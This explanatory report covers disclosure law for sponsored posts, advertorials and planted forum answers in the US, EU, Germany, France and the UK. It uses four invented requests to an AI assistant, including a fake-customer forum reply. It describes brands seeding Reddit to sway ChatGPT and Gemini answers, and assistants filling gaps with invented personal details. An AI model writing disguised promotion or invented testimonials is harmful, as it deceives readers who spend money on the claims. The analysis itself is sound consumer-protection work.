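# Undisclosed Sponsorship, Native Advertising and Influencer Copy Drafted by AI

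## What disguised promotion is and who takes part in it

Disguised promotion is paid promotion that hides its origin. A business rewards someone for a favourable message about its product, and readers take the message for the independent view of a customer, a journalist or an online personality they follow. The term covers undisclosed sponsorship, unlabelled articles that pass for news, and astroturfing, which makes an organised campaign look like the spontaneous views of unconnected people.

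Disguised promotion in music goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when musicians took money to promote sheet music, according to NPR's *Was your favorite music influencer paid to post that song?* (2026). Record labels later secretly paid radio disc jockeys to play songs. Changes to American sponsorship law in 1960 effectively outlawed those payments in broadcasting, but the agency that regulates broadcasters has no jurisdiction over social media, where a similar trade now goes on.

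People also ask AI assistants to write such promotion. An assistant here means an AI system built on a language model that writes text at a user's request. The requester is the person or firm that asks for the text, and the audience is the people who will read it once it is published. The audience takes no part in the conversation with the assistant and usually does not know it happened.

### The parties

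In March 2015 the American retailer Lord & Taylor launched a clothing line with a campaign that involved nearly all the usual parties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces the law against deceptive advertising, charged the company with deceiving consumers, and it agreed to settle in 2016. According to the FTC, Lord & Taylor paid for an article in the online fashion magazine *Nylon* and edited it. It also gave 50 fashion influencers a free paisley dress and between $1,000 and $4,000 each to post a photo of themselves in it. The influencers could style the dress as they liked, but their contracts required them to tag the retailer's account and use a campaign hashtag, and the company approved every post in advance. Neither the article nor any of the posts disclosed that Lord & Taylor had paid for it. Over two days the influencers' posts reached 11.4 million Instagram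 users, and the dress sold out.

Lord & Taylor was the sponsor, the business that pays for the promotion or otherwise rewards it. The influencers were endorsers, people whose opinion or experience the message appears to reflect. *Nylon* was the publisher, and a paid article on its pages benefited from the credibility of the unpaid ones. Many campaigns also use an intermediary, such as an advertising agency or an influencer's manager. One specialist agency charges brands from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 mentions on Reddit, a large network of user-run discussion forums, according to EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?*

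The drafter is whoever composes the words, and that can be any of these parties or someone they hire. The music influencers who spoke to NPR said that creators do the drafting. A record label or agency asks for the creator's rate, often in the form of a "rate card" that lists fees by platform and format. The creator submits a draft video, posts it once the label or agency approves it, and then gets paid. One creator charged $150 to $400 a video and another roughly $300 to $600. Lord & Taylor, by contrast, helped shape the text of the *Nylon* article.

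An AI assistant that takes the drafter's place ordinarily only writes the copy. It receives a request, perhaps just a line or two naming the product, platform and tone, and returns finished text that the requester can post, edit or discard. The sponsor does not pay it. It normally cannot see where the text is published or whether someone adds a disclosure label first, and it knows of any payment only if the requester mentions it or the wording of the request implies it.

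The assistant can still contribute much of the content. A short request leaves gaps, which the assistant may fill with details that nobody supplied, such as a bad week before the discovery, a friend who recommended the brand, or a small complaint that makes the praise believable. A human copywriter can invent these details too, but one working on a campaign will often have met the client and seen the contract.

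### The main forms

A sponsored post is a social media post that a creator makes in return for money, free products or some other reward. It is ordinary advertising if it is plainly labeled, but it becomes disguised promotion when the creator hides the reward, sometimes at the sponsor's request. A TikTok creator with 1.1 million followers told NPR that record labels and agencies often explicitly ask creators not to disclose payment, and that creators expect a disclosed post to perform worse. Influencers generally avoid disclosure to seem authentic and to protect their engagement, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden advertising.

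Style helps conceal the promotion. The Fader's *How music promo learned to blend into your feed* (2026) describes how music marketers want a song to blend in with an account's usual content. The opinion in such a post may be sincere. All the creators NPR interviewed said they took money for songs they would probably have promoted anyway.

An affiliate review recommends a product and links to a shop that pays the reviewer a commission on each resulting sale. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which explain how the agency applies the law to endorsements, give the example of a blogger who reviews coffee makers. The blogger writes independently of the manufacturers but earns a share of every purchase made through the links. If the blog does not mention the commission, readers cannot take it into account when they judge the review.

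Native advertising is paid content made to match the look and style of the unpaid content around it, and an advertorial is native advertising in the form of a news or magazine article. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC imagines a kitchen-cabinet company that pays an online lifestyle magazine to create and run "10 Must-Haves for a Great Kitchen". Most of the pictures show the sponsor's cabinets, but because the piece has the same layout as the magazine's other articles, readers are likely to think the magazine's writer chose what to feature. In a subtler example, a running-shoe company places an article about training mistakes in a fitness magazine, and the tips include a recommendation of the company's own shoes for preventing injury.

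A planted forum answer is a reply or comment from a brand, or from someone working for it, that passes for the view of an unconnected person. It is one form of brand seeding, the practice of planting a brand's own messages in forums, reviews or websites as if unconnected people had written them. In an example from the FTC's Guides, an employee of a robot manufacturer praises the firm's new product on a discussion board whose members do not know where the employee works. Marketers can also pose as fans. NPR reported that in March 2026 the founders of the marketing agency Chaotic Good Projects spoke publicly about creating fake fan accounts to post, comment and share clips for the musicians they promoted, and that fans were furious.

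Planted answers are now also used to influence chatbots. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, struck deals to draw on Reddit's forums, and brands place stealth marketing there in the hope that ChatGPT and Gemini will mention them, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators of a forum on supplements and experimental drugs banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said sellers were spamming the forum for this purpose. Planted answers can therefore reach people who never open the forum. These people see the brand's claim in a chatbot's reply, where, as *Position* (2026) argues, it can serve as evidence without looking like promotion.

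Some firms have fully automated the drafting of planted answers. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes a demonstration of a tool called Reply Guy. The user enters a company name and a web address, the tool suggests keywords for finding suitable discussions, and moments later its replies appear in the comments under other people's posts.

### What falls outside

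Open advertising is paid promotion that its audience recognises as such. A label often makes this clear, but sometimes the context is enough. The FTC gives the example of a shoe advertisement on a financial news site that copies the site's fonts and colours but carries a slogan and a picture of the shoe. It probably needs no label because hardly anyone would mistake it for financial news. The same is largely true when a podcast host reads out an obvious commercial. Brands can also join forums openly. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) lists Sonos, General Motors and Spotify among the companies that have used Reddit to answer customers or correct the record.

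A sponsored article is not always an advertisement. If a shoe company pays a fitness magazine for a feature on beautiful holiday spots that promotes none of the company's products, the FTC does not regard the article itself as advertising.

Unpaid enthusiasm is harder to tell apart from disguised promotion, because the words can be identical. In another case from the FTC's Guides, a dog owner buys a more expensive food with their own money and posts that the dog's fur is softer and shinier. The owner is only a customer of the manufacturer, so the post is not an endorsement, by which the agency means an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone other than the sponsor. If the owner instead got the bag free through a marketing programme whose members agree to review what they receive, the same praise becomes an endorsement. The free bag is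 a material connection, roughly a tie that the audience would not expect and that could change how much weight they give the praise. Neither a reader nor an AI assistant could tell the two posts apart from the text alone.

Getting help with the words, from a person or an AI, does not by itself make a promotion disguised. Ordinary ghostwriting means writing words that someone else will publish as their own. Politicians and executives rely on it, and so does anyone who asks an assistant to tidy up a restaurant review. It matters to the audience whether the named speaker really holds the view and had the experience. Under the FTC's Guides, an actor who reads an infomercial script calling a fitness machine the best they have ever tried is making an endorsement, because viewers will take the opinion as the actor's own. In its answers to common questions, the FTC accepts that brands may give influencers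 pre-written posts, provided the influencers are being truthful.

### Four test requests

Later sections refer by name to four requests, all invented for this report. In each, the assistant has only the information stated here.

In THE CAPTION, a sleep-gummy brand has paid a creator 800 dollars, and the creator wants a post that sounds "like I just found these". The creator is both requester and endorser, the brand is the sponsor, and the creator's followers are the audience. It is unclear from the request whether the creator has tried the gummies or plans to label the post as sponsored. The requested post would present the gummies as a chance discovery, though the creator is actually posting about them for a fee.

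In THE ARTICLE, a mattress firm wants a piece in the style of a local newspaper's health page. The sponsor makes the request itself, and no individual endorses the product, so the credibility would come from the format. The firm might intend to buy space in a real newspaper, which might print "Advertisement" over the headline, or it might put the piece on its own website, designed to look like a newspaper. In either case, every sentence about sleep and back pain could be accurate.

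In THE FORUM ANSWER, a marketing employee asks the assistant to write a reply as a satisfied customer, whom the assistant would have to invent. This goes further than what the robot manufacturer's employee did in the FTC's example. That employee concealed a job but did not necessarily claim to be someone else.

In THE FAN POST, a customer with no tie to the maker wants an enthusiastic post about a pair of shoes. The customer is in the same position as the dog owner, except that a ghostwriter drafts the post. There is no sponsor and nothing to disclose. The finished text might still look much like THE CAPTION, with the same warm first-person voice and the same brand name in the opening line. An assistant that treated every glowing product post as suspect would fail this customer without benefiting anyone.

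In each case, the requester is in the conversation and can explain themselves, argue, or take the job to another drafter. Readers of the caption, the health page or the forum thread can do none of this, although they may spend money or change what they take at bedtime because of what they read. The four requests raise the question of what an assistant owes the requester and what it owes the audience that will rely on the result.

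## Which ties to a seller must be disclosed in the United States

In the United States, the audience's right to know about a hidden payment rests mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Under the standard set out in the FTC's policy statements and summarised in FTC (2016), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide about a product.

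Withholding information can be deceptive. In its 1983 statement on deception, the FTC listed failure to disclose information about pyramid sales among its examples of misleading practices. According to FTC staff, an act is deceptive if it misleads even "a significant minority" of consumers.

### The status of the Endorsement Guides

The Endorsement Guides explain how the FTC applies Section 5 to endorsements. Although they appear in Part 255 of Title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, they are not binding rules. The FTC calls them "administrative interpretations" of the laws it enforces, and departing from them is not in itself illegal. In the preamble to its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the agency accepts that any enforcement case would have to establish a breach of Section 5 itself. One public commenter on the draft wanted marketers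 to have to prove that their audience already understood a tie. The agency replied that it has the burden of proving that a connection is material and cannot shift that burden.

The Guides still matter because they show which conduct the FTC is likely to pursue. A case can end in an order to refund consumers and follow set rules in future. The FTC can also seek substantial civil penalties from a company that receives a Notice of Penalty Offenses, a formal warning about specified practices, and then engages in them. The law firm Proskauer traces the notice's passage on undisclosed ties to a 1984 case, *Cliffdale Associates*, in which testimonials did not reveal that the people giving them personally knew the manufacturers or marketers. The FTC last revised the Guides in July 2023, and that text was still in force in June 2026.

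### What counts as an endorsement

Under the definition given earlier, a message is an endorsement if it promotes a product on a seller's behalf and consumers are likely to take it as the opinion or experience of someone other than the seller.

In the FTC's view, a famous racing driver who praises a brand of tyres in a commercial is an endorser, because many viewers will assume that the driver believes the praise. An announcer whom viewers know only as a drug company's spokesperson, and who claims no personal experience of its pain remedy, is not an endorser, because the announcer plainly speaks for the company. An endorser need not say anything. A golfer who appears in an advertisement hitting drives with an identifiable ball endorses the ball, and a student whom a developer pays to stream its new game endorses the game by appearing to enjoy it. FTC staff also count as an endorser a blogger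 whom a car company pays to write about wanting its new sports car, even if the blogger has never driven one. A paid review that mentions some faults is still an endorsement.

A review can become an endorsement after publication if the seller uses it to promote the product. A film critic's newspaper review is not an endorsement, but it becomes one when the film's producer puts an excerpt in an advertisement. Similarly, an ordinary customer's review of dog food becomes an endorsement if the manufacturer features it on its homepage.

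An endorser does not have to exist. In 2023 the FTC widened its definition of an endorser to include anyone or anything that "appears to be" an individual, group or institution, so that it would cover writers of fake reviews and organisations that exist only on paper.

### The test for a tie

Under Section 255.5 of the Guides, a connection between an endorser and a seller must be disclosed if it might materially affect the weight or credibility of the endorsement and the audience does not reasonably expect it.

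The FTC does not require disclosure of a connection that the audience already expects, which is why much celebrity advertising carries none. When a film star praises the taste of a food in a television commercial, viewers ordinarily assume that the star was paid, so the FTC requires no disclosure, whether the fee was $1 million or a royalty on every sale. One commenter on the 2023 revision argued that endorsers should always disclose every connection. The FTC answered that silence does not deceive an audience that already expects a connection, so Section 5 gives the agency no power to demand disclosure.

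FTC staff reject the general excuse, sometimes offered by creators, that everyone knows influencers take money. Some influencers are paid by brands and others recommend products only because they like them, so a follower who knows how the industry works still may not know which kind of post they are reading. A creator must disclose a tie if a significant minority of the audience does not understand or expect it. That audience includes people who do not follow the creator but can see the post.

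The FTC concedes that a few influencers may be so closely identified with a brand that almost everyone knows about the relationship. It declined to name any, and said that finding out whether this is true of a particular endorser might take empirical testing. Few people drafting a caption will have such evidence, and FTC staff advise disclosing the relationship when in doubt.

The Guides' example of a physician shows how the two conditions work together. In a television advertisement, the physician calls an anti-snoring product the best they have seen. Viewers expect a doctor in an advertisement to receive reasonable pay, so the FTC does not require disclosure of an ordinary fee. They are unlikely to expect that the doctor owns part of the company or takes a percentage of gross sales. Either fact would probably change how much they trust the praise, so the advertisement should disclose it.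 If the company instead pays the physician to post about the product on social media, the post should disclose even an ordinary fee, because readers there are more likely to expect an independent professional opinion.

### Money, gifts, jobs, family and prizes

Payment is the most obvious material connection, and the exact amount rarely matters. FTC staff say that an endorser who received $100 and one who received $1,000 can both say they were "paid". One commenter wanted influencers to publish their fees, but the FTC was not convinced that consumers are generally misled by not knowing them. The audience does need to know what kind of tie exists. If an app developer gives a reviewer a 99-cent app and $50, a reviewer who mentions only the free app misleads readers, who will assume there was nothing else. Saying "paid" is also not enough for an employee or co-owner.

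Creators should also disclose a paid relationship in some posts that the payment did not cover. If a company pays a creator to endorse its product on Facebook and Instagram, and the creator also endorses it on Snapchat for free, the creator should disclose the relationship on Snapchat too. A skin care influencer with an endorsement deal should also disclose it when criticising a competing brand, according to FTC staff.

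Free and discounted goods count as ties to a seller, even if they are unrelated to the product under review. So do services and travel. A tennis player who praises an eye clinic on social media should disclose that the clinic performed their surgery free or at a significantly reduced price. A blogger should disclose that a company paid for their flights and hotel to attend a launch. There is no minimum value. A one-dollar coupon may be too trivial to affect anyone's judgement, but FTC staff point out that a steady supply of small gifts could suggest that the recipient hopes for more.

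Commission from affiliate links is material for a similar reason, since the writer, like the coffee blogger described earlier, earns money when readers buy. Links that earn the writer nothing need no disclosure. A manufacturer that lists all its authorised sellers also does not have to disclose that some of them pay it referral fees, as long as it does not favour those sellers.

Employment counts as a tie to the seller even when the employer doesn't pay extra for the praise. The FTC says the robot manufacturer's employee in the earlier example should disclose the job because it would probably affect how much weight members of the discussion board give the posts. The same applies on retail and review sites. FTC staff say the same of a shop's employees who review other companies' products on the shop's website, and of advertising agency employees who promote a client.

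Ties of family or friendship may need to be disclosed even when no one is paid. If a restaurant owner invites relatives to eat free before the opening and they post about it, FTC staff advise them to disclose both the family relationship and the free meal. Authors who agree to review each other's books also have a tie, even though neither pays the other, because a bad review could end the arrangement.

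Even the chance of a reward may require disclosure. In one FTC example, a student earns points for each post about an advertiser's products and can exchange them for concert tickets or electronics. The student should disclose this arrangement. An entry in a draw for $1,000 or the prospect of appearing on television could also require disclosure. In another example, an advertiser films diners giving their opinion of a new burger. If a sign on the restaurant door told them about the filming, the advertisement should tell viewers so, because the diners may have praised the burger to get on screen. If they learned of the filming only after giving their opinion, no disclosure is necessary, even if the advertiser then offers them money, because neither incentive could have influenced what they said.

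### Harder cases

A free product often needs to be disclosed even if the seller didn't ask for a post, but not always. Suppose knife manufacturers send free knives to a YouTube reviewer because of the reviewer's audience, hoping for a review. Even if the reviewer feels no obligation or bias, FTC staff advise disclosure, because what matters is how viewers would judge the review if they knew the knives were free. Disclosure isn't needed when a shop's tracking system automatically gives buyers of one dog food a coupon for a free bag of another. The manufacturer doesn't ask for reviews and the recipients have no reason to think it expects any, so the FTC doesn't treat their posts about the food as endorsements.

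The FTC agrees that a connection to a seller probably becomes less material over time, but it has refused to set a period. Suppose a company gave a streamer a $60 video game in return for a live stream, and the streamer still plays it a year later. FTC staff think the gift would probably stop mattering to fans after some time, since someone who still chooses the game after a year probably likes it. A free $50,000 car would likely be different. For endorsers under contract, FTC staff advise companies to keep monitoring posts for a reasonable time after the contract expires, such as a few months. An endorser would therefore be unwise to stop disclosing the day after the last payment. The case for disclosure is weaker a year later, though a large fee may matter to readers for longer than a free game.

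A founder who praises the firm under their own name has disclosed the tie only if readers can recognise it. FTC staff say that influencers who sell their own brand should disclose their ownership unless it is obvious from the endorsement. By that reasoning, "I started this company because I slept badly" needs no further disclosure, but a founder whose name most readers do not know should add one to "Best mattress I've ever owned". Stating the job on a profile page is not enough, because many people will see only the post.

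Employees who reshare company news should disclose their job if the share could look like promotion of the company's products or services. FTC staff suggest wording as simple as "Check out my company's great new product". A notice that the office will close on Friday needs no disclosure because it promotes nothing. News about the firm itself is less clear, because the FTC defines "product" to include a company or brand. An employee who shares an article about the firm's award with the words "best in the business" should probably mention working there.

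### The four requests

The caption clearly meets both conditions. Followers would weigh the praise differently if they knew about the 800 dollars, and they are less likely to suspect a fee because the post sounds like a chance discovery. The creator must disclose the payment but not the amount. The creator must also have tried the gummies before describing any experience of them, because FTC staff treat a made-up experience as separately deceptive.

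THE ARTICLE has no named endorser, so the test for ties fits it less naturally. But readers may take the piece as a newspaper's judgement, and the FTC's definition of an endorser includes an apparent institution. The FTC's closest example is a trampoline manufacturer that runs a review site in the name of what seems to be an independent institute. The agency calls the site deceptive because it falsely appears independent. A mattress firm that publishes its article on a website made to look like a local paper would be in much the same position. If the firm buys space in a real newspaper and the paper clearly marks the piece as an advertisement, readers already know about the tie.

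The employee in THE FORUM ANSWER has the same kind of tie to a seller as the robot manufacturer's employee and would have to disclose it. The invented customer is a separate falsehood, and disclosing the job would not correct it.

The fan post needs no disclosure because the customer, like the dog owner who paid for the food, has no connection to the maker. The FTC treats such praise the same way on social media and on an independent review site. Help from an AI assistant doesn't create a duty to disclose, since the test concerns the relationship between the speaker and the seller. The customer would have to disclose the offer if the maker had promised a discount on the next pair or an entry in a valuable prize draw in return for the post.

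### What the Guides do not reach

The FTC's authority covers only commercial speech, so it has no jurisdiction over political advertisements. The Guides do not cover a creator who is paid to praise a candidate, although the same creator would have to disclose a fee for praising sleep gummies. The FTC treats buying fake followers to impress potential clients as deceptive, but acknowledges that it cannot act against someone who buys them out of vanity.

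Product placement is another partial exception. In the FTC's opinion, merely showing a brand in someone else's entertainment programme does not require disclosure under the FTC Act, although television stations have separate duties under broadcasting law. But if talk show hosts take money to play a video game on air and react with delight, they are endorsing it and the ordinary test applies.

US law can apply to people who live abroad. For example, a video blogger in London who makes sponsored videos about products also sold in America has to follow US law if it is reasonably foreseeable that the videos will reach and affect American consumers.

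### Enforcement and lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 the FTC brought another case over hidden ties, this time against Publishing.com, which sells courses on self-publishing, including one called AI Publishing Academy. The FTC alleged that the company had not disclosed that some of its testimonials came from employees or people with material connections to employees. These ties were jobs and personal relationships, much as in the robot and restaurant examples. The FTC says the final order requires the company and its principals to disclose any unexpected material connections with endorsers or reviewers, along with any incentives for posting reviews.

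Private lawsuits have focused more on influencers. The FTC Act does not let consumers sue, but some state laws do. *Ghost Advertising* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how plaintiffs sue under these state laws and use the FTC's guidance to show what a company should have disclosed. In June 2026 a plaintiff filed a proposed class action against the clothing company Gymshark under New York's consumer protection law. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Gymshark Hit With Class Action Over Alleged Influencer Marketing Practices*, the plaintiff alleges that some posts had no disclosure and that others hid it among hashtags or deep in long captions.

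Plaintiffs in these suits usually argue that they paid a "price premium": secret endorsements made a brand look more popular than it was and so raised its prices, and every buyer overpaid. Buyers suing the fashion retailer Shein on this theory want more than $500 million, according to Morgan Lewis' *Influencer Marketing Class Actions on the Rise* (2025), and the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025.

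Courts have not been very receptive to buyers' lawsuits over undisclosed sponsorship. Alin Pop bought Luli Fama swimwear for his spouse after seeing his favourite Instagram influencers wear and tag the brand. He said he had not known that the company was paying them, and he sought over $10 million for himself and other buyers under Florida law. A trial court dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025. In *Pop v. LuliFama.com LLC*, Judge Branch (2025) wrote that a claim of this kind amounts to an accusation of fraud, which federal procedure requires a plaintiff to set out in detail. Pop had not identified which influencers' posts led him to buy, when he saw them or which products they showed.

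A month later a federal judge in Illinois threw out a suit over supplements that the manufacturer, Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, had allegedly paid influencers to promote. The buyer complained that she had not known about the payments, but she had not claimed that the supplements were ineffective or worse than advertised, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hi-Tech Defeats Deception Claims Over Influencer Sponsorships* (2025).

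Other cases have ended without a ruling on the merits. *US Influencer Disclosure Class Actions*, a page from the influencer-marketing vendor Make Influence, reports that a class action against the fashion retailer Revolve continues only as individual arbitration and that one against Alo Yoga appears to have settled.

These outcomes do little to narrow the duty to disclose. A buyer who sues for damages must link specific posts to a specific purchase and show a loss. The FTC needs to show only that the failure to disclose was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their decisions, even if the product works exactly as the post claims.

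## How European and British law treats hidden commercial intent

The FTC considers whether an endorser has a tie to the seller that the audience would not expect, while the test in European law is whether consumers can recognise a message's commercial intent, meaning that it serves a trader's business. The central text is the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so each country wrote this one into national law, with a deadline of June 2007.

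The Directive covers anything a trader does, omits or communicates that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A trader is anyone acting for business purposes, and also "anyone acting in the name of or on behalf of a trader". The consolidated text of 27 September 2026 keeps that definition (European Union, 2026). A creator who earns a living from brand deals can therefore be a trader in their own right and also act on behalf of the brand. The customer in THE FAN POST is not acting for business purposes or on behalf of a trader, so the Directive does not apply to the post.

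### Failing to identify commercial intent

Under Article 7(2), a trader misleads consumers by failing to identify the commercial intent of a practice "if not already apparent from the context". The omission must also cause, or be likely to cause, the average consumer to take a decision about the product that they would not otherwise have taken. Such decisions include whether to buy, on what terms, and whether to keep what they bought.

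The caption would probably breach this article. The creator posts for a fee, "like I just found these" doesn't disclose it, and followers may well buy the gummies because they believe the creator found them by chance. The wording could also count as a misleading action under Article 6, which covers deception about "the motives for the commercial practice" even where the information is factually correct.

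The Directive's preamble describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". This is not a statistical test, and national courts must judge for themselves how a typical consumer would react. FTC staff, by contrast, treat a practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority. A post that fools many people but not the typical reader could therefore be deceptive in the United States and lawful in Europe. The gap narrows when a trader targets a particular group, such as teenagers, because the court then considers the average member of that group. The court does the same when a trader could foresee that a practice would sway only people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity.

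Whether disclosure is needed depends largely on whether the context already makes the commercial intent apparent. In a case about the media company BuzzFeed, which earned commission from links in its articles, the court accepted that consumers know advertising pays for free websites, but held that they would not assume editorial articles themselves earned money through links to shops. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court ordered BuzzFeed to stop recommending products this way without indicating the promotional purpose, and considered an inconspicuous notice insufficient. The judgment was not yet final when the Observatory reported it. FTC staff reject, on similar grounds, the excuse that everyone knows influencers take money.

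### Practices that are unfair in all circumstances

Annex I of the Directive lists practices that are always unfair. Point 11 prohibits traders from paying to promote a product through "editorial content in the media" unless the content, or an image or sound that consumers can easily recognise, reveals the payment. The Directive calls this undisclosed promotion an advertorial, so in European usage the word often refers to unlabelled pieces.

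For most practices, a court has to examine the circumstances and decide whether the practice was likely to distort the average consumer's decisions, but it skips that step for those listed in Annex I. Once a claimant has shown that a trader paid for editorial content in a magazine and that nobody made the payment clear, the magazine cannot defend itself by arguing that every sentence was accurate or that readers would have bought the product anyway. Under the Directive, only the EU legislature can change the list.

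The claimant still has to show that the conduct fits the description. If the mattress firm in THE ARTICLE pays a local newspaper to run its piece among the health stories without a label, point 11 applies almost word for word. Printing "Advertisement" clearly over the headline would take the piece outside the ban. If the firm puts the piece on its own website, designed to look like a newspaper, point 11 fits less well because no independent publisher has taken payment. A regulator could still use Article 7(2), or a separate ban in Annex I on traders who hide that they are acting for business purposes.

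### What counts as payment

Because point 11 applies only where a trader has paid, advertisers have an incentive to argue that they did not. The fashion retailer Peek & Cloppenburg Düsseldorf made this argument after it ran a promotion with the magazine *Grazia*, which invited readers to a private shopping night at the retailer's shops and showed pictures of goods that would be on sale. The retailer supplied the pictures free of charge, and the two companies were to share the costs of the event. A separate company, Peek & Cloppenburg Hamburg, sued the Düsseldorf company for failing to disclose a paid promotion. The Düsseldorf company replied that it had paid no money for the article.

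On a referral from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-371/20 (2021) that payment for editorial content need not be money. The trader need only provide something of economic value that has a definite link to the content. Free use of copyright-protected pictures of the retailer's goods could qualify, though the national court had to decide whether the facts met the test. The judges noted that the Directive's language versions differ, with the English "paid for" suggesting a sum of money and the French *financer* being broader. They gave more weight to the purpose of the ban, which is to protect consumers and their confidence in the neutrality of the press.

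The European Commission's *Legal Brief #6* (2023), written for influencers, applies the ruling to free hotel rooms, haircuts, test drives and commission from affiliate links. It treats point 11 as directly relevant to social media. That reading is plausible but not settled. Luzak and Goanta's *#paidpartnership Means More than Money* notes that the Court of Justice had not yet ruled directly on influencer marketing, and asks whether point 11 could reach it. The phrase "editorial content in the media" describes a fashion magazine better than a creator's holiday photos. If a court decided that point 11 did not cover a post, the claimant would have to rely on Article 7(2) and show a likely effect on consumers' decisions. This is usually not hard to show for a paid recommendation, but the defence could contest it.

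Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive, quoted in Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, the brand, the creator or both can be responsible for a breach, depending on the circumstances. A brand can be liable even if it had no editorial control over the post, although control could affect how far it is liable.

### Germany

Germany has dealt with unpaid posts in more detail than the Directive. In September 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on three Instagram influencers whose posts tagged or linked to brands. It held that a fitness influencer should have labelled a post promoting a brand of jam, because the brand had paid her. ICTbusiness reports in *Paid Influencers in Germany Must Label Posts as Advertisements* that the court dismissed a case against the television presenter Cathy Hummels over a post about a stuffed toy because nobody had paid her for it, even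 though the post led people to the manufacturer's site.

The court treated payment as decisive because German media law has its own rules on online advertising, and when a speaker promotes another company, those rules apply only if they receive consideration, meaning money or something else of value. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that general unfair competition law should not undermine these more specific rules. An influencer whose unpaid, unlabelled post complied with media law therefore could not be in breach of the general duty to reveal commercial intent.

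The German legislature wrote a similar rule into section 5a(4) of the Unfair Competition Act (UWG), effective 28 May 2022. Under this section, a person who promotes someone else's business has no commercial intent if they neither receive nor are promised consideration from that business. But the law presumes that they received or were promised it unless they can offer credible evidence otherwise. A receipt for the product or a sworn statement might be enough.

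The presumption exists because a competitor or consumer association can see the post but not the contract, the bank transfer or the parcel. The influencer knows whether there was a deal and is better placed to produce evidence. The presumption disadvantages honest enthusiasts who bought the product themselves but didn't keep the receipt.

### France

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes EU law on influencer marketing as fragmented across consumer protection, digital and audiovisual rules, and notes that France and Spain have added national legislation. France's law of 9 June 2023 applies to people who use their standing with an audience to promote goods, services or causes in return for payment or benefits in kind. It originally required promotional content to carry the words *Publicité* ("advertising") or *Collaboration commerciale* ("commercial collaboration"), clearly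 legible throughout the promotion. An ordinance of November 2024 relaxed this to allow equivalent wording suited to the format.

Prescribed wording avoids arguments over whether followers understand an abbreviation or an evasive phrase. It does little to settle whether a post was promotional, and a creator who denies having a deal will not use either label.

### The United Kingdom

Britain copied the Directive's ban on unlabelled paid editorial content almost word for word into the Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008 and kept it after leaving the EU. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced those regulations in April 2025 but retains both the ban and the general duty to make commercial intent clear. The larger change is that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, no longer has to go to court. It can now decide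 for itself that a business has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

*Social media endorsements* (last updated September 2025), the CMA's guidance for content creators, defines payment as any form of incentive or reward, including commissions, discounts, loans on better terms than the public could get, and gifts of any product. The guidance applies regardless of follower count, and everyone involved in making the content must take responsibility for labelling it. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces the advertising industry's own codes and can publicly name creators who ignore them.

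The CMA is also strict about wording. It accepts "ad", "advert", "advertising" and "advertisement", and advises creators to avoid "#gifted", "#sponsored" and "#collab". A creator with followers in France and Britain could comply with French law by writing *Collaboration commerciale* but fall short of the CMA's guidance by shortening it to "#collab" in English.

Like the FTC's Guides, this guidance is the regulator's interpretation of the law. A court could interpret the law more narrowly, but few creators will want to litigate the question.

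### Three cases compared

European and British law treat a creator who takes a fee and hides it in the same way, but they differ when no money is paid or when the creator is also the seller.

| Case | United States (FTC) | Germany | United Kingdom (CMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid post that tags a brand | No disclosure | No label, but the creator may have to show that there was no consideration | No label |
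| Free product, no contract | Usually disclose | Label if the gift counts as consideration for the post | Label |
| Creator promoting their own shop | Disclose unless obvious from the post | Label unless apparent from the circumstances | Label the post itself |

None of the three countries requires a creator to label an unpaid tag, but their rules differ. In the United States, a post by someone with no connection to the seller is not an endorsement. In Britain, the duty to label arises only when there is an incentive. In Germany, the creator may have to produce evidence that the tag was unpaid.

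Tagging another account doesn't prove that a post is an advertisement. In the Dutch data from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, experts sorted 551 Instagram posts without an adequate disclosure into 127 hidden advertisements and 424 organic posts. Another account was mentioned in 93.7% of the hidden advertisements and 12.7% of the organic posts, or about 119 and 54 posts respectively. A rule that presumed payment from a mention would therefore have been right roughly two times in three in this sample. However, the sample came from registered professional influencers, and some of the mentions may have been of friends rather than brands. The rate for ordinary users is surely much lower. For professionals, a presumption of payment looks reasonable if the creator can rebut it, but harsh if not.

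The systems differ more on free products sent without a contract. Suppose a cosmetics firm sends a creator a lipstick, asks for nothing in return, and the creator posts about it. The CMA gives the plainest answer, that the creator must label the post. FTC staff usually advise disclosure too. The Commission's brief is more tentative. It argues that companies send such packages to advertise and implicitly expect coverage, so creators had "better" consider disclosing.

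The caution reflects the ruling in *Peek & Cloppenburg*, which requires a definite link between the benefit and the content. An unrequested lipstick has value, but its link to a particular post is weaker than the link between photographs and the article they were supplied for. In Germany, the examples of consideration in the explanatory notes to the 2022 amendment include products that a creator may keep, so relying on the absence of a contract would be risky. In practice, a creator who labels the lipstick post will be safe everywhere.

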